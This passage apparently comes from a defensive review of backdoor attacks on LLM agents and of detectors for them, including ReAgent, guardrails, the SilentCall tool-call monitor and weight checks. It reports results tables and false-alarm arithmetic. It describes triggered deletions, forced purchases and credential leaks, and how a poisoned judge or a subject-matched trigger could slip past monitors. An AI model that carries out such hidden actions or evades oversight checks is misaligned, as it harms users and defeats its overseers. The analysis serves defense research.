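In one test, asking the judge to explain its decisions cut the false positive rate (FPR) from 38% to 6% and the ASR from 14% to 10%. The explanation also identifies the suspicious action, so a person can check it and dismiss a false alarm.

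### How well the checks worked

The team trained agents on three kinds of task from AgentInstruct, with a trigger in the user's request. A mention of a text file made the operating-system agent delete text files. The word "update" made the database agent delete the rows it had just updated, and "sneaker" made the shopping agent buy Adidas. An "action-only" backdoor shows up only in the agent's actions, while a "thought-action" backdoor shows up in both its thoughts and its actions.

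Each cell gives the ASR that remained with ReAgent running, followed by the FPR.

| Task | Backdoor | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Thought-action | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% |
| Operating system | Action-only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% |
| Database | Thought-action | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Database | Action-only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% |
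| Web shopping | Thought-action | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% |
| Web shopping | Action-only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% |

ReAgent does best on the database tasks with GPT-3.5, where the attack succeeds 4% of the time and 2% of harmless runs are flagged. In these tasks the agent deletes records when the user asked it to update them, which is a plain contradiction. The worst result is for the shopping agent built on Llama3-8B, which made the attacker's purchase undetected 48% of the time, while ReAgent flagged 22% of harmless runs. A developer could probably tolerate a false positive rate of 5% in some settings, but stopping about one in five ordinary purchases would make a shopping agent useless.

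The comparison does not include an undefended agent, so we can't tell exactly how much of the reduction is due to ReAgent. This hardly matters for the database and shopping tasks, where the attacks succeeded in 84% to 99% of runs when the agent only rewrote the request. On the operating-system task, the thought-action backdoor succeeded in only 46% to 58% of runs with rewriting, and it may not have worked every time even without a defense.

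A stronger model may help. With GPT-4o on the operating-system task, the attack success rate was 12% and the false positive rate was 6%. Agents without a backdoor set off the alarm in 5% to 6% of their operating-system runs.

Many of the false alarms came from trivial differences in wording. If the user asked for a price below $40 and the reconstructed request said "within my price range", the judge sometimes marked the two as inconsistent. It could also treat "need to purchase" and "looking for" as different requests because one sounds more urgent.

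### When the alarm comes too late

The check on each action can run before the agent's software executes it, so an alarm could prevent the harm. The reconstructed request is available only at the end of the task. By then, a thought-action backdoor has already deleted the records, because its thoughts and actions agree and the check on each action doesn't stop it. For these backdoors, the low ASRs in the table often mean that the attack would be detected after the harm was done. Late detection is still useful if the developer can restore a backup, but it doesn't help much if the agent has sent a password to a stranger.

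It is also unclear whether the reconstruction uses only the agent's thoughts. The team says it does, but the instructions for the database task also refer to the commands. In the team's worked example, the thoughts mention only the salary update, yet the reconstructed request includes the deletion. If the reconstruction does use the commands, that may explain why the GPT-3.5 version caught action-only backdoors about as well as the step-by-step check did. A developer who copies the method should include the actions, because an attacker can more easily make the thoughts look harmless than disguise a deletion.

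### A judge that may be compromised

ReAgent's most worrying feature is that the model judging whether a run is suspicious is the same model the attacker trained. The team assumes that a backdoored agent can still analyze text. This is reasonable if the attacker doesn't know about ReAgent, but one who does could add training examples in which the model approves its own planted actions. The team did not test this attack.

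The judge's output can be contradictory even without sabotage. In the database example, its reply labels the real and reconstructed requests consistent, then flags the deletion as suspicious. The method allows a separate, trusted model to be used as the judge, which would remove the conflict of interest.

Poisoned data made up half of the training set in all of these experiments. A supplier who contributes a few dozen trajectories might plant a weaker backdoor, but the agent might also keep more of its usual behavior around the planted action. It is an open question whether that would make the action easier or harder to notice.

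### Harmful choices that fit the request

The team acknowledges that ReAgent struggles when a clean agent could reasonably have taken the attacker's action. For example, buying Adidas sneakers is a correct response to a request for sneakers. The checks can catch the purchase only if the agent emphasizes the brand in its thoughts, so that the brand appears in the reconstructed request.

The team's shopping example shows how weak that clue is. The user asks for Stan Smith sneakers, the agent buys a pair, and ReAgent raises an alarm because the reconstructed request includes the word "Adidas". But Stan Smith is an Adidas shoe, so a clean agent would have bought the same thing, and a person reading the explanation should have dismissed the alarm.

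An Observation-Attack would probably be harder to catch. The agent searches normally and then picks the attacker's brand from the results, and its thought could be only that the item meets the requirements. The action would match the thought, and the reconstructed request would match the real one. All three of ReAgent's test triggers were in the user's request, so its tests don't cover this case.

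A thought-action backdoor, which writes its malicious plan into the thoughts, is different from a Thought-Attack, which changes intermediate steps but leaves the final output correct. ReAgent's evaluation did not test Thought-Attacks as such. In the Thought-Attack that makes an agent always send text to one translation tool, the thought names the tool, the action calls it, and the reconstructed request is to translate the text. A judge that objected because the user never mentioned the tool would also have to object to a clean agent's choice of tool.

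A model's thoughts can also be a poor guide to its final answer. In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models whose visible reasoning stays sound while they give the answer the attacker wants.

### Token probabilities

Another approach checks how confidently the model writes its text rather than what the text means. A poisoned model should give unusually high probability to the words its attacker planted, so a defender can compare its probabilities with those of a trusted reference model. Feng and colleagues borrowed this idea from defenses for chat models, including CleanGen, and applied it to the agents in their test bed.

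The planted words got slightly higher probabilities on average, but the difference varied between tasks. A detector based on this difference did only modestly better than chance. Feng and colleagues think the signal is weaker in agents because the harmful words may come several steps after the trigger and are mixed with retrieved text and tool output.

A simpler explanation may be that most attacks in their test bed insert text into what the agent reads and do not retrain its model. These attacks leave the weights clean, so a method that looks for abnormal weights has little to detect. The result is a good reason not to rely on token probabilities against attacks in general, but it is weak evidence about backdoors from poisoned trajectories.

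### Guardrails on live agents

Guardrail models missed most of the poisoned data when Boisvert and colleagues used them to screen training data. The team also ran two guardrails, Granite Guardian and Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, on the trained agents. The guardrails read the agent's observations and actions and ended the task if they found anything unsafe. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

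| Source of the backdoor | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied data, shop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supplied data, websites | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Tampered environment, shop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tampered environment, websites | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

The supplied data here had a very high share of poison, 50% for the shop and 25% for the websites. The largest drop in ASR was seven points, and the ASR stayed between 85% and 100% throughout. LlamaFirewall did better in one test, where it lowered the ASR from 54.6% to 36.8% for a 3-billion-parameter agent that had learned its backdoor in the shop and was then tested on airline tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with less poison, the ASR was slightly higher with the guardrail than without it, so the gain was not reliable.

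The team's choice of filters explains much of this. LlamaFirewall checked for attempts to override the agent's instructions, insecure code and hidden characters. Granite Guardian checked for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and harmful or unethical content. Neither was set to check for a tool call that sends a customer's address to a server.

Neither guardrail stopped a single attack in the shop test with the tampered environment. This failure is harder to excuse because the trigger was a crude block of instructions to the agent, which a filter against injected instructions should recognize.

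Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a defense has to take the whole interaction into account. ReAgent does this to some extent, but the attacker may control its judge. A more promising design uses a separate model to check the whole conversation.

### A monitor for tool calls

*SilentCall* describes such a monitor and tests it on the paper's own backdoor, the credential leak triggered by the system date. The monitor checks each tool call in two stages before the call runs.

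A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads the call in isolation and labels it safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. If the label is critical, a general language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The researchers trained the classifier on 11,671 labeled calls, none of which contained the credential leak. They then tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands, of which 6,826 were harmless and 3,181 contained the leak.

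| Monitor | Leaks caught | FPR | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.4% | 0.004 s |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 s |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 s |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 s |

The division of labor works well because many commands look dangerous in isolation, such as those that change permissions or schedule a job, but the judge can see that the user asked for them. The delay would also be shorter in normal use, because almost a third of the test calls were leaks, which always went to the judge. If every call were harmless, only about one in six would go to the judge, and the average delay with the 2-billion-parameter judge would be about 0.2 seconds.

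The 100% detection rate shows only that the monitor consistently recognizes one command, because all 3,181 leaks used the same command in different conversations. That command was also easy to suspect, since it sent the machine's stored settings to an outside address and the classifier had been trained on credential theft as a category. The classifier would probably label a call to an attacker's translation service "safe" and not send it to the judge.

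The two leaks that the smallest judge missed suggest a way around the monitor. In both conversations, the user was asking about credentials for the same cloud service that the leak used, and the judge decided that the call was a reasonable step. The match was a coincidence because the trigger was a date, but an attacker could use the subject itself as the trigger. Every leak would then occur in a conversation that seems to justify it. The larger judges blocked both calls, but two cases are too few to show that they would resist such an attack.

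The judge's settings also matter. An earlier version that sampled its replies with the usual amount of randomness caught only 73% of the leaks and flagged 29% of harmless calls. The judge's explanations are not always reliable, and the 2-billion-parameter judge once correctly blocked a leak but named a destination that was not in the call.

An FPR per call also adds up over a long task. If an agent runs 20 commands and each harmless one has a 1.73% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

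$$1 - (1 - 0.0173)^{20} \approx 30\%$$

### Two checks before deployment

The researchers caught the same backdoor in two other ways, which need the model's weights but not a live user.

One is to run the model at a high temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. If $z_k$ is the model's score for option $k$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

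$$p_k \propto e^{z_k / T}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ from 1 to 2 turns odds of 1 in 10,000 into odds of 1 in 100, so a backdoored model that almost never makes the malicious call on ordinary requests may make it occasionally at the higher temperature. At $T = 2$, the poisoned models made the call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger. Models trained only on the harmless half of the data never made it in 12,000 attempts at high temperature. The researchers flag a model if the call appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 attempts.

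They recognized the call by searching for text they knew it contained. A developer would not know what to search for. The developer could use the classifier instead, but it flags 16% of harmless commands, and a model at high temperature produces plenty of strange commands. It would probably be more useful to list all the flagged calls and look for one that recurs, because the leak would appear at least 60 times in 3,000 attempts.

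The other check compares the model's weights with those of its base. For each block of weights, the researchers computed the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_x\,\lvert F_{\text{tuned}}(x) - F_{\text{base}}(x)\rvert$$

and kept the highest value. For the 4-billion-parameter model it was 0.0067 with the backdoor and 0.0030 for a clean model trained the same way. For the 8-billion-parameter model the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The larger clean model had moved further than the smaller poisoned one, so no fixed threshold would work. The defender has to train a clean twin with the same recipe, and in this test the twin also used the attacker's own harmless data. Real defenders would have neither the data nor a guarantee that the published recipe is true. The researchers suggest the method for the sites that host models, but did not test how much mismatch it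 tolerates.

A fourth check, which compared poisoned and clean models on four tests of truthfulness, bias and safe behavior, failed to reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one on the truthfulness test, and the poisoned models did slightly better on a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. All of this evidence comes from one trigger, one malicious call and two sizes of one model family.

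### How many alarms are real

The share of attacks that a detector catches and its FPR don't tell a developer how much to worry about an alarm. That also depends on how common attacks are. Take ReAgent's result for the thought-action backdoor on operating-system tasks with GPT-3.5, where 24% of attacks got through and the FPR was 5%, and suppose that one task in 1,000 contains the trigger. If the 24% are all attacks that ReAgent missed, it catches the other 76%. Out of 100,000 tasks:

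- 100 contain the trigger, and ReAgent flags 76 of them
- 99,900 are harmless, and ReAgent flags 4,995 of them

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.76}{0.001 \times 0.76 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = \frac{76}{5{,}071} \approx 1.5\%$$

About 66 of every 67 alarms are false. Catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only to about 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or the trigger would have to appear in about one task in 16. The tool-call monitor does better, but if one call in 1,000 were a leak, only about 5% of its alarms would be real with the 2-billion-parameter judge and 13% with GPT-5-nano.

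Such a detector may still be worth running. At five minutes per alarm, checking the 51 or so alarms from 1,000 tasks takes a little over four hours and finds about three attacks in four. A bank might pay for that, while the maker of a free shopping assistant would not. Automatically stopping every flagged task would be worse, since it would interrupt one harmless task in 20.

Counting alarms won't reveal whether the agent is compromised, because in this example the backdoored agent sets off the alarm in 5.07% of tasks and a clean agent would do so in about 5%. The content of the alarms is more useful. False alarms tend to be about many different things, such as a price or a quantity, but the 76 real ones would all be about deleting text files that nobody had asked the agent to delete. A developer who sorts the alarms by the action they flag could spot that group long before reading all 5,071,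 provided the attacker's action looks wrong when it turns up 76 times.
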